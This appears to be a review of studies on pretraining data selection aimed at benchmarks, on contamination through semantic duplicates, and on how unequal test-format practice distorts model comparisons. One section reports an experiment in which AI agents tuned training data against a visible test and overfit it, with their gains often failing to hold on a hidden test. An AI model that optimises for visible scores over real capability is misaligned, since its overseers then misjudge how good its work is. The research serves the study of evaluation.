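On DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting Core gave the best Core score but did no better than unfiltered text on Noncore, the 39 other benchmarks. DCLM-Baseline scored 1.7 points lower on Core and 2.1 points higher on Noncore, so comparing the two models on Core alone would have favored the one that did worse on Noncore.

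Targeting Core tied with unfiltered text on the Noncore average, but the results varied by category. Scores for common sense, language understanding, reading and world knowledge rose by 0.3 to 3.5 points, while the score for symbolic problem-solving, which covers mathematics and logic, fell from 22.5 to 20.8. No Core benchmark concentrates on such problems, so targeting Core did little to favor text that teaches them. If the five categories were weighted equally, BETR would gain about 0.8 points over unfiltered text, still well short of DCLM-Baseline's 2.7.

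On Nemotron-CC, selecting data to target Core improved on unfiltered text by 3.5 points on Noncore and 2.6 points on Core, but it still scored below DCLM-Baseline on Noncore. Targeting a narrow set of benchmarks can therefore improve a model broadly, but less than a filter with a broader target.

Targeting Noncore did about as well as DCLM-Baseline on both groups. The 0.2-point difference on Core is within the usual variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.24). The averages don't show that on PIQA, reaching the same accuracy took about twice as much computation with the data chosen for Noncore as with unfiltered text.

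DCLM-Baseline may have had an advantage on Noncore because its developers used benchmarks to test candidate training examples for their classifier, and the 39 Noncore benchmarks come from their evaluation suite. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that most data selection is tuned to benchmarks in a similar way, since developers try a filter, look at the scores and adjust it. On this view, other methods already target benchmarks, and BETR only does so explicitly.

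### Targeting one benchmark at a time

The trade-off is clearest when BETR has a single target. These models have the same size but trained on 140 billion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb:

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Easy | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 56.1 | 27.4 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 74.1 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
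| ARC-Easy | 58.4 | 48.1 | 81.1 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 76.6 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 79.7 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, and the unfiltered model scored only 27.4% after such a short run. Targeting MMLU raised the score to 53.0%. Targeting HellaSwag left MMLU almost unchanged at 28.7% but cut TriviaQA accuracy by more than half.

Targeting one benchmark sometimes raised scores on related ones. Targeting ARC-Easy raised the MMLU score to 48.1, achieving about four fifths of the gain from targeting MMLU itself. Both tests draw on school and textbook knowledge, so the same pages help with both. Targeting WinoGrande gave the highest score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, although targeting LAMBADA itself came within 0.2 points. But five of the ten single targets gave a lower Core average than unfiltered text.

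### Why a few extra targets do not help

The team drew targets from Noncore in two random orders and tested on Core to see how many targets a general model needs. Accuracy hardly changed between one target and five. It then rose steadily with more targets, in both orders and on both pools.

They do not explain the early plateau. One likely reason is that BETR always keeps the same amount of text, so each new target leaves less room for the others. Adding the first few targets may replace one narrow selection with another that is no closer to Core. With dozens of targets, most kinds of Core question will resemble at least one of them, and each target contributes only its closest matches.

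The choice of target text matters as well as its variety. The team also tried targeting text from particular sources instead of benchmarks. After 140 billion tokens, targeting a collection of mathematics problems gave a Core average of 60.4, close to the 60.9 from targeting all 39 Noncore benchmarks. Targeting scientific papers gave 52.6 and computer code 52.3, both worse than the 56.0 from unfiltered text. Targeting all the sources together gave 59.6, less than the mathematics problems alone.

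### Larger models do better with looser filtering

The tests above kept 10% of the tokens. The team also tried keeping 3%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, with Core as the target. They fitted this rule for the best percentage to keep:

F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

When the number of arithmetic operations in training, C, grows tenfold, the best percentage of data to keep rises by a factor of about 1.8. The strictest filter, which kept 3%, did best at 10²⁰ operations, and keeping 10% was best at around 10²². Extrapolating the curves gives 30% at 10²³, but the largest run used 6 × 10²¹. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best percentage rose more slowly, to a predicted 10% at 10²³.

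A small model trained briefly cannot learn everything in even the best-matching documents, so each weaker match takes the place of a better one. A larger model learns more from the close matches and has more to gain from less similar text that covers different material. Repetition does not explain the trend, because the models trained on each document only once.

The best percentage seems to depend more on model size than on the length of the run. In the main experiments, model size and training tokens grew together, each roughly as the square root of computation, and ten times as many tokens made the best percentage about 3.2 times as large. With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the same increase in tokens made the best percentage only 1.35 times as large.

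Mizrahi and colleagues hope that combining looser filtering with varied targets will resolve the conflict between specialised and general ability in very large models. They chose the percentage that gave the highest accuracy on Core, the group of tests they targeted, so the experiment does not show how strict a filter should be for untargeted tests.

### Checks for leaked questions

BETR would be good at finding any benchmark questions in the pool. The team therefore searched the documents for runs of 8 to 13 words shared with the Core test sets, and cut out each match with up to 200 characters on either side. Models scored 62.3 with this cleaning and 62.5 without it. Choosing documents by their similarity to the test questions instead of the training questions gave 62.4, so BETR gained almost nothing from using the test questions.

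These checks covered only DCLM-RefinedWeb. The team did not clean Nemotron-CC because 1.9 trillion of its tokens are text that a model rephrased, and word matching cannot detect reworded questions. Word matching also misses semantic duplicates in ordinary web pages. The cleaning covered only Core, and the Noncore targets included the questions later used to measure Noncore accuracy.

Scores on the training and test questions are nearly equal, so the gain is unlikely to come from memorised test questions. But both sets come from the same source, so the comparison cannot show whether the gain comes from a broader skill or from familiarity with the benchmark's style and vocabulary.

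### Matching words alone

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found that matching a benchmark's vocabulary can raise its score without any measure of meaning. They used the cross-entropy between the benchmark's word frequencies and the corpus's:

H = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the corpus. If a word's share of the corpus doubles, each of its occurrences in the benchmark takes one bit less to encode. A lower H means that the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus.

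The team scored each document by how much removing it would change H, and kept those that brought the corpus closest to seven target benchmarks. They kept 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the documents in DCLM, a web corpus, and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens. Each stricter filter raised accuracy on the seven targets, by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in H. Accuracy on four untargeted benchmarks fluctuated with no trend.

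The word frequencies of the four non-target benchmarks overlapped with those of the targets by 60%, about as much as each target overlapped with the other six. Even so, a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on a second corpus, FineWeb-Edu, gained 1.8 points on the targets but only 0.8 on the rest.

Leaked questions explain little of this gain, since 3.4 of the original 4.1 points on DCLM remained when the team removed documents that shared 13-word sequences with the benchmarks, selected again and retrained. Kim and colleagues describe their gains as an upper limit for a known target and do not expect them on unseen targets. They also tried BETR with the same seven targets, and it also raised accuracy on those seven and lowered it on the other four benchmarks.

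Their largest trial is harder to interpret. They filtered the web pages used in a late training stage of a 30-billion-parameter model and ran that stage for 200 billion tokens. The model scored 74.3 on MMLU, compared with 71.2 before that stage and 75.6 after 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture. There is no unfiltered run of 200 billion tokens to compare it with, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the filter.

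### Combining several targets

How a developer combines targets can matter as much as which targets they choose. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), from ByteDance, compares BETR with a method that matches documents by which neurons they activate most strongly in an existing language model. The comparison used models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens.

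When each model was trained on data selected for one benchmark and tested on that benchmark, BETR beat random selection by an average of 3.9 points and the neuron method beat it by up to 5.0. The team then selected a separate set of documents for each of six benchmarks and merged the sets into one training corpus. BETR's average fell to 0.5 points below random selection, while the neuron method still beat random selection by 2.7 to 3.6 points. Mizrahi and colleagues had combined targets differently, by ranking documents against all the examples together. Every benchmark tested in the comparison was also a target, so the results don't show how either method affects untargeted skills.

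*OPUS* (2026) also scores each document by its similarity to the closest benchmark example. It uses the best matches as a small reference set that guides the choice of data throughout training.

### AI agents that tune data against a visible test

In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (September 2026) asked AI agents to improve training data. Each agent could inspect the data, write code to change it, submit a training set and see the resulting model's score on a visible test. The training method was fixed, and each agent had 24 hours and up to 20 attempts. The team then ran a second test, hidden from the agents, on the model with the best visible score.

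They tried seven language models as agents, three times each, on three tasks:

* **Tool use.** The agents had to clean a set of about 40,000 examples of calling software functions, 42% of which the team had deliberately corrupted. The hidden test was a separately built benchmark of the same skill.
* **Retrieval.** The agents chose and arranged examples for a small search model. The visible test used five search datasets whose sources also appeared in the training data, and the hidden test used five others.
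* **New knowledge.** The agents wrote questions and answers to teach later facts to a model that had learned only from text published before 1931. The hidden test measured whether it still knew the older facts.

The table gives visible and hidden scores, with the agents' results averaged over all seven models:

| Task | Baseline: visible / hidden | Agents: visible / hidden | Reference data prepared by people: visible / hidden |
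|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 70.5 / 55.2 | 81.3 / 58.4 | 81.7 / 60.2 |
| Retrieval | 34.4 / 31.1 | 39.0 / 29.3 | 40.6 / 34.8 |
| New knowledge | 39.1 / 47.8 | 54.3 / 48.3 | 48.4 / 48.6 |

In tool use, the agents gained 10.9 points on the visible test and 3.3 on the hidden one. Uncorrupted data gave almost the same gain on the visible test but 5.1 points on the hidden one, so the agents' repairs were better suited to the visible test than to tool use in general. On the knowledge task, the models learned many new facts with little sign of forgetting, but that task's hidden test did not measure whether they could use those facts elsewhere.

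On retrieval, every agent's average score was above the visible test's baseline but below the hidden test's baseline. GPT-5.6-Sol had the best visible average, 40.5, and the worst hidden average, 26.2. Of the 21 individual runs, 18 ended below the hidden baseline. Some of the visible gain comes from picking the best of many attempts on that same test.

The data that people prepared raised scores on both retrieval tests, so the two tests did not require opposite choices. One run by Qwen-3.8-Max also had the highest visible score of all, 41.7, and the highest hidden score of any agent, 32.0. Yuan and colleagues could not use the visible scores to tell that run from one by Kimi-3, which scored almost the same on the visible test but 29.7 on the hidden one.

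## Whether gains reach new items and related tests

AutoDataBench showed that a gain on one test can come with a loss on another, but its agents changed many things about the data at once. A more direct experiment is to train a model on half of a benchmark, then evaluate it on both halves and on a related test. A gain that reaches the untrained half but not the related test is an example of shallow generalisation.

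### Test questions in other words

One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contains a longer request for a function that does the same to nested lists of integers. The solutions provided for the two requests work differently, but a programmer who has either one can answer both. The training example is therefore a semantic duplicate, meaning a training item that is worded differently from a test item but whose solution is enough to solve it.

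Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its earlier training text for such duplicates. As in BETR, they converted the texts and test questions into vectors and ranked the texts by cosine similarity to each question. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label whether close matches were duplicates, and trained smaller models on those labels.

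All of the MBPP questions had at least one duplicate among their 100 closest matches, as did 77.5% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The MBPP result is solid, because the single closest match was already a duplicate for 90% of the questions. For CodeForces that share was only 28%, and rare errors by the judge can add up over 100 matches per problem. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of pairs would flag about 63% of problems that had no duplicate. The judge made no such error on 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs that people had labeled, but 23 pairs are too few to rule out a 1% error rate. However, it missed about 30% of the cases where the test problem was a special case of the training problem, which would make the reported figure too low.

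Some pairs are duplicates only in a loose sense. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but noticing this takes programming skill. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm.

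Standard filters match words, so they miss such duplicates. The filter for Olmo 3 looked for shared sequences of 13 words or tokens, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 looked for sequences of 20. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases and found that only Gemini 2.5's developers mention a check based on meaning, which they don't describe.

Such filters also miss translated test questions. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA3-8B on translated test questions, then tested it in English. Spanish translations raised its MMLU score from 63.8% to 80.6%, and French ones raised its score on MathQA, a mathematics test, from 42.0% to 95.1%. Three methods of detecting memorised text found almost none of this contamination. The researchers proposed replacing each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions.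 This makes the test easier for a model that understands the question, but a model that has learned all those options as correct answers has trouble choosing between them.

Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of about half of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark the developers used to evaluate the model. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that training stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase, but reinforcement learning might have raised the score without them.

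### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

The team then made its own duplicates. For each benchmark, it fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the items and tested the model on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions.

They used three benchmarks, each with a related test:

* **MuSR** has murder mysteries with two suspects. A program builds each one from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity, so the team could generate a new story from the same tree. The related test was True Detective, a set of detective puzzles.
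* **ZebraLogic** asks, for example, which neighbour owns which pet. The team paraphrased the puzzles, reordered the clues or swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. The related test was ARC Challenge, a set of science questions.
* **MBPP** duplicates had reworded questions and new solutions. The related test was HumanEval, another set of Python problems.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Rows with no added training show the score on the whole benchmark in both columns.

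| Benchmark and added training | Trained half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, none | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
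| MBPP, none | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, every kind of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, so it made no difference whether the model had trained on a version of a particular mystery. The model probably learned from Claude's solutions how to work through mysteries of this type. The fine-tuned model reached 86–87% with Claude's solutions and 81–83% with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which is less accurate than Claude on MuSR.

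Training on exact copies of half the ZebraLogic puzzles raised the score by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other half. But Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half of all the puzzles, so the other half was not really new to it. Training on semantic duplicates gave little or no gain, and training on the most heavily rewritten puzzles lowered the score by more than 8 points.

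Training on exact copies of half the MBPP questions raised scores by about 17 points on that half and only 2 on the other, which looks like memorisation. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports a similar result for pretraining, where copies of the MATH test set raised small models' scores through memorisation. With semantic duplicates of MBPP questions, the gains were closer to 12 points on the trained half and 4 on the other, measured from each half's own starting score. Without that adjustment they appear to be about 9 and 7 points, because the original model already scored about 6 points higher on the untrained half.

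### What the related tests can show

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains were mostly shallow, because scores on the related tests usually stayed the same. Their evidence for gains within a benchmark is stronger than their evidence that the gains did not extend to related tests. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on True Detective, about what guessing would give, so the test may have been too hard to show a moderate improvement. ARC Challenge mainly measures knowledge of science, so a model could become much better at logic puzzles without scoring higher on it.

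Of the related tests, HumanEval most closely matches its benchmark, MBPP, and it showed transfer. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, while training on exact copies lowered the HumanEval score by 6.1 points. The team suspects that the semantic duplicates were richer training data, because Claude had written several solutions with different structures for each exercise and explained the code line by line. This is a single noisy result, but it suggests that varied versions of the same exercises can teach a skill that exact copies do not.

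The fine-tuning method may also have limited transfer. The team used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They point out that any such limit would apply equally to every version of the training data. That makes the comparisons between versions fair, but full fine-tuning might have produced more transfer.

### Similar items that are not duplicates

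As a control, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the items in its existing training data most similar to the benchmark questions. The MuSR score barely changed, from 66.0% to 65.3–68.6%, and the MBPP score rose by only 2.4 points. The ZebraLogic score fell from 36.9% to 22.9%.

The result suggests that over-sampling by topic can add text that resembles a test without raising the score. For MuSR, however, even the closest matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40, and the team found no similar mysteries in the data. The control therefore tested only loosely related text and cannot show whether over-sampling real detective puzzles would raise the score. Selecting similar documents did work for BETR, but it was applied over a whole pretraining run.

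### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Training only on duplicates is artificial, so the team also mixed them into ordinary fine-tuning data. They based the proportion on MBPP. In a random sample from the 0.1% of training texts most similar to a given question, about 40% were duplicates of it, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training texts overall. To match this rate, they made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries and put these 500 examples into a set of 10,000, replacing 5% of the ordinary data.

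These are the accuracies after ten passes over the data:

| Model and half of MuSR | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, trained half | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, other half | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained half | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, other half | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained half | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
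| Qwen3.5 9B, other half | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. The gain depended on how long the models trained. After five passes, Olmo 3 showed no statistically significant gain over ordinary data on either half, while Qwen3.5 had already gained 12.6 points on the other half. In an earlier version of the experiment, Olmo 3 gained only about 4 points on the other half and Qwen3 gained none.

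If the estimate is right, the rate is realistic for simple programming exercises, but not for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The team also reports finding tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP question among about 350 million texts. That would be far lower than 4 in 10,000, although the count may include only the closest matches.

Shallow gains can still be useful. Some developers aim to bring every common task into the training distribution, and the resulting model would mostly be given new items from familiar sources. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this goal is reasonable, but doubt that achieving it would be equivalent to handling unfamiliar tasks.

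### Behavioural test suites

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, earlier measured how gains shrink as the test data becomes less like the training data. They used behavioural test suites, collections of small checks on specific behaviours. For example, a model that classifies opinions should label "The movie was not good" negative, and should not change its answer about a person when the person's religion changes. Each behaviour belongs to a broader class, such as negation or fairness.

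They trained BERT models on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and checks from the suite. In one version the training covered every behaviour, and only the individual test cases were new. In others they left out a behaviour, a whole class, or every check of one type, such as those that require an answer to stay the same. The scores combine the pass rate on the suite with performance on ordinary test data, using a harmonic mean, so a model has to do well on both:

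| What was new in the suite test | Opinion of a text | Same question or not | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (no suite training) | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Individual cases | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
| Behaviour | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Class of behaviour | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |
| Type of check | 71.9 | 75.3 | 62.9 |

Scores rose by about 20 points on every task for new cases of familiar behaviours. On new behaviours, almost all of that gain disappeared for reading comprehension, but most of it remained for opinion classification. Some of the gain for opinion classification also remained on new classes.

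Training on one behaviour can harm performance on a closely related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. A model trained only on pairs like the first can learn that swapping the names never changes the meaning, and then get every pair like the second wrong.

When the last stage used only the suite, some models learned to pass it by methods that failed elsewhere. One reading model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Averaged over all tasks and training methods, models scored 67.5% on ordinary tests when the last stage used only the suite and 88.0% when it also included ordinary data. Including ordinary data gives the same benefit as replay in continued training.

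### Training that did reach other tests

The split-half experiments trained the model to reproduce worked solutions. Several 2026 studies instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions, and found gains on separately built tests.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on computer-generated logic problems. Fine-tuning on written proofs gave 97.3% accuracy on held-out problems, and reinforcement learning gave 90.3%. But only reinforcement learning raised the average on eight other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered it by about 24 points after a single pass through the training data, a drop large enough to suggest forgetting as well as a lack of transfer. Reinforcement learning did not produce transfer when the rewards ignored whether the answer was correct.

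*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast with problems about relations such as "in front of" and "behind". Fine-tuned models reached 100% on the relations they had trained on, but their gains transferred little to other relations. Reinforcement learning raised a measure of consistency on twelve new relations from 60.0% to 83.5%, although this was the better of two runs. The new relation words appeared in the same kind of problem, so this result is closer to a gain on held-out items than to a gain on a related test.

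Two other studies used tests further from their training data. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on technical questions, with a language model grading its answers against detailed criteria. The trained model gained 8.7 points on GPQA, the science benchmark, and less on GSM8K and MATH. The researchers chose the checkpoint by its score on held-out training questions rather than on the benchmarks, so the choice did not inflate these gains. *Trace* (2026) trained image-reading models on a wide range of generated visual puzzles. Average scores rose on 21 of 24 outside benchmarks for a model with 3 billion parameters and on all 24 for one with 7 billion.

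However, gains from reinforcement learning do not always transfer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on mathematics improved performance on some other tasks but caused forgetting on others.

A high score on the training task also doesn't reliably predict transfer. *Reasoning Core* (2026) compared small models trained on one generated task at a time. The tasks that transferred best to a separate reasoning benchmark were those a model ended up partly solving, not those it mastered completely. Some of the mastered tasks may have had so few possible answers that the model could succeed without learning much.

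In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), three small models trained on generated grid puzzles scored at most 2.0–3.5% on ARC-AGI, and more training on the familiar puzzles did not steadily help. ARC-AGI is harder as well as different, so the researchers also ran a test that changed only the size of the grids. After training on small grids, one model scored 58.5 points lower on large ones. Transfer from large grids to small ones was generally better.

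## Comparing models that were prepared differently for a test

If one model's training included many multiple-choice questions and another's did not, part of the difference between their scores on the same test may come from that practice, even if neither model saw any of the test's questions.

### Practice without the test's questions

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as using knowledge about a test's task or format during training. For example, Qwen's developers put instruction data into pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing trial models on benchmarks, which also counts. BETR, which selects web pages that resemble benchmark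 questions, is an unusually direct case.

A model trained on leaked test data, including semantic duplicates, can score well by recalling the answers. Practice on other multiple-choice questions is different because it doesn't reveal those answers. It teaches the model that a question may come with four lettered options and that the expected reply is one letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they object to comparing models that have had different amounts of it.

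### Newer and older models at equal computation

The researchers tested 56 base models (models without fine-tuning), ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare them fairly, they estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each model's pretraining as six times its parameters times its training tokens. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens used about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

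The team divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention practices like Qwen's at about that time. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings. They then fitted this formula to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining computation and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold c_e, older models do no better than random guessing. Above it, α is the gain in accuracy for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average difference in accuracy between a newer model and an older one that used the same computation.

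In an invented example with base-10 logarithms, r is 0.25, c_e is 22 and α is 0.2. An older model with 10²³ operations is one unit above the threshold, so its predicted accuracy is 45%. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same computation has a predicted accuracy of 52.3%.

That value of θ is for MMLU. On GSM8K, θ was 0.191, so newer models were ahead by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The formula fitted well, with R² above 0.9.

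The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for three passes. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models, many of which had previously scored no better than guessing, had improved much more than the newer ones.

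### Recreating the difference

Newer models may differ from older ones in other ways, such as having better-filtered web pages in their training data, so the team also deliberately created a difference in preparation among the older models alone. They kept one copy of each model unchanged and fine-tuned another on the same practice data for one pass, using only models trained with at least as much computation as the smallest newer model. They then fine-tuned both groups further.

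| Comparison | Difference on MMLU, in points | Difference on GSM8K, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after identical fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning of both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A single pass of practice thus produced a difference slightly larger than the one between the two generations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues expected it to be larger, since every model in the practised group had trained on the task, while some of the newer models may not have. The experiment proves that practice is enough to cause a difference of this size, but not that it caused the original one, because better mathematical text in pretraining could have had the same effect on GSM8K.

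### The same questions in another format

Changing the format of a test gives stronger evidence. In MMLU, the prompt lists all four answers and the model picks one. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag also have four possible answers, but testers usually present them in a "cloze" format. The prompt contains only the question, and the model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

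The team ran all three tests in both formats:

| Test | Difference between newer and older models, cloze | Difference, multiple choice | Multiple choice, after identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

None of the differences in the cloze format was statistically significant. The newer models' advantage appeared on ARC and HellaSwag only when the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice, and it disappeared from MMLU when they removed the answer options. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain this pattern, because a model that had memorised an answer should also give it a high probability in the cloze format.

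The team concludes that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not because they know more. Smaller models, for example, tend to choose option A regardless of the question, and more knowledge of medicine or law would not correct that.

The cloze format also has weaknesses. A question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" makes little sense without the options, and a correct answer in unusual words may get a low probability. Cloze scores could therefore miss some real differences in knowledge. But these weaknesses would cancel the newer models' advantage on all three tests only by coincidence.

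The fine-tuning for ARC and HellaSwag used the same multiple-choice questions as the fine-tuning for MMLU, so practice with the format helped even on HellaSwag, whose material is quite different. Practice with one format does not always help with another, as the theory-of-mind experiment showed.

### Effects on claims about progress

Unequal preparation for a test can make one family of models look better than another. Before all the models were fine-tuned in the same way, Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of computation, and all the Pythia models scored no better than chance. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose with computation in almost the same way for all three families.

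Unequal preparation can also exaggerate progress over time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each level of training computation, once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the two curves. Fine-tuning all the models identically shrank that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Progress per unit of training computation was therefore real but modest. Users still benefited, because Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar training computation but costs far more to run.

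Practice also lowered the amount of computation at which ability seemed to appear. Without it, the older models began to do better than guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice questions, that threshold was 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times lower. Many of the smaller models apparently contained enough knowledge to answer some of the questions but could not use the format.

### Rankings after equal practice

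If unequal preparation distorts scores, it should also make model rankings differ between benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested this with 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks. It ranked the models on each benchmark twice, once as released and once after fine-tuning every model on that benchmark's training set.

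To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, D, B. Of the six pairs of models, the tests order two differently (B and C, B and D) and four the same way, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1.

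For the released models, τ averaged 0.52 over all 276 pairs of benchmarks. After fine-tuning, it averaged 0.76 and was higher for 274 of the 276 pairs. If no models tie, two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards.

Tests of similar skills had also disagreed. τ between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. For NQ-Open, where the model must write the answer to a factual question, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

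After fine-tuning, the subject of a test made little difference to how the models compared. The medical benchmarks agreed with the general question-answering ones (0.81) as well as they agreed with each other (0.80). A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Fine-tuning does not seem to have created this factor, because the base models' perplexity already predicted their scores after fine-tuning.

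Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models and tests. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank a very large model above a very small one. That could inflate both averages, although it does not explain the rise from one to the other. The team also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the remaining 24 are benchmarks where the method works.

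### What the method measures

Zhang and colleagues measure what a model can achieve after adaptation, which they call its potential. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should care more about potential than about scores on release. Release scores matter more to someone who uses a chatbot unchanged, because a model that could learn to answer in the right format still answers badly until it is trained to. The researchers accept that ordinary testing remains useful for judging models used this way.

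The method has demanding requirements:

* **A training set.** The 2026 study used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, which excludes many tests written purely for evaluation.
* **Access to the model.** The tester has to be able to fine-tune it, and the companies with the strongest models do not release their parameters.
* **Computation.** The team fine-tuned each of the 61 models separately for each of the 24 benchmarks, at three learning rates, which comes to 4,392 training runs. They stopped at 14 billion parameters to limit the cost. The 2025 study went up to 70 billion, but its main experiments covered only two benchmarks.

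Tuning the prompt separately for each model, as Jeong and colleagues did for medical models, is a less demanding way to reduce the effect of unfamiliar formats, but it cannot make up for one model having trained on thousands of practice questions when another has not.

### Was it only the format?

When identical fine-tuning removes a difference between models, it may have evened out their practice with the format or taught the weaker ones something the others already knew. The first explanation is more convincing for MMLU, because using the cloze format removed most of the difference without any fine-tuning.

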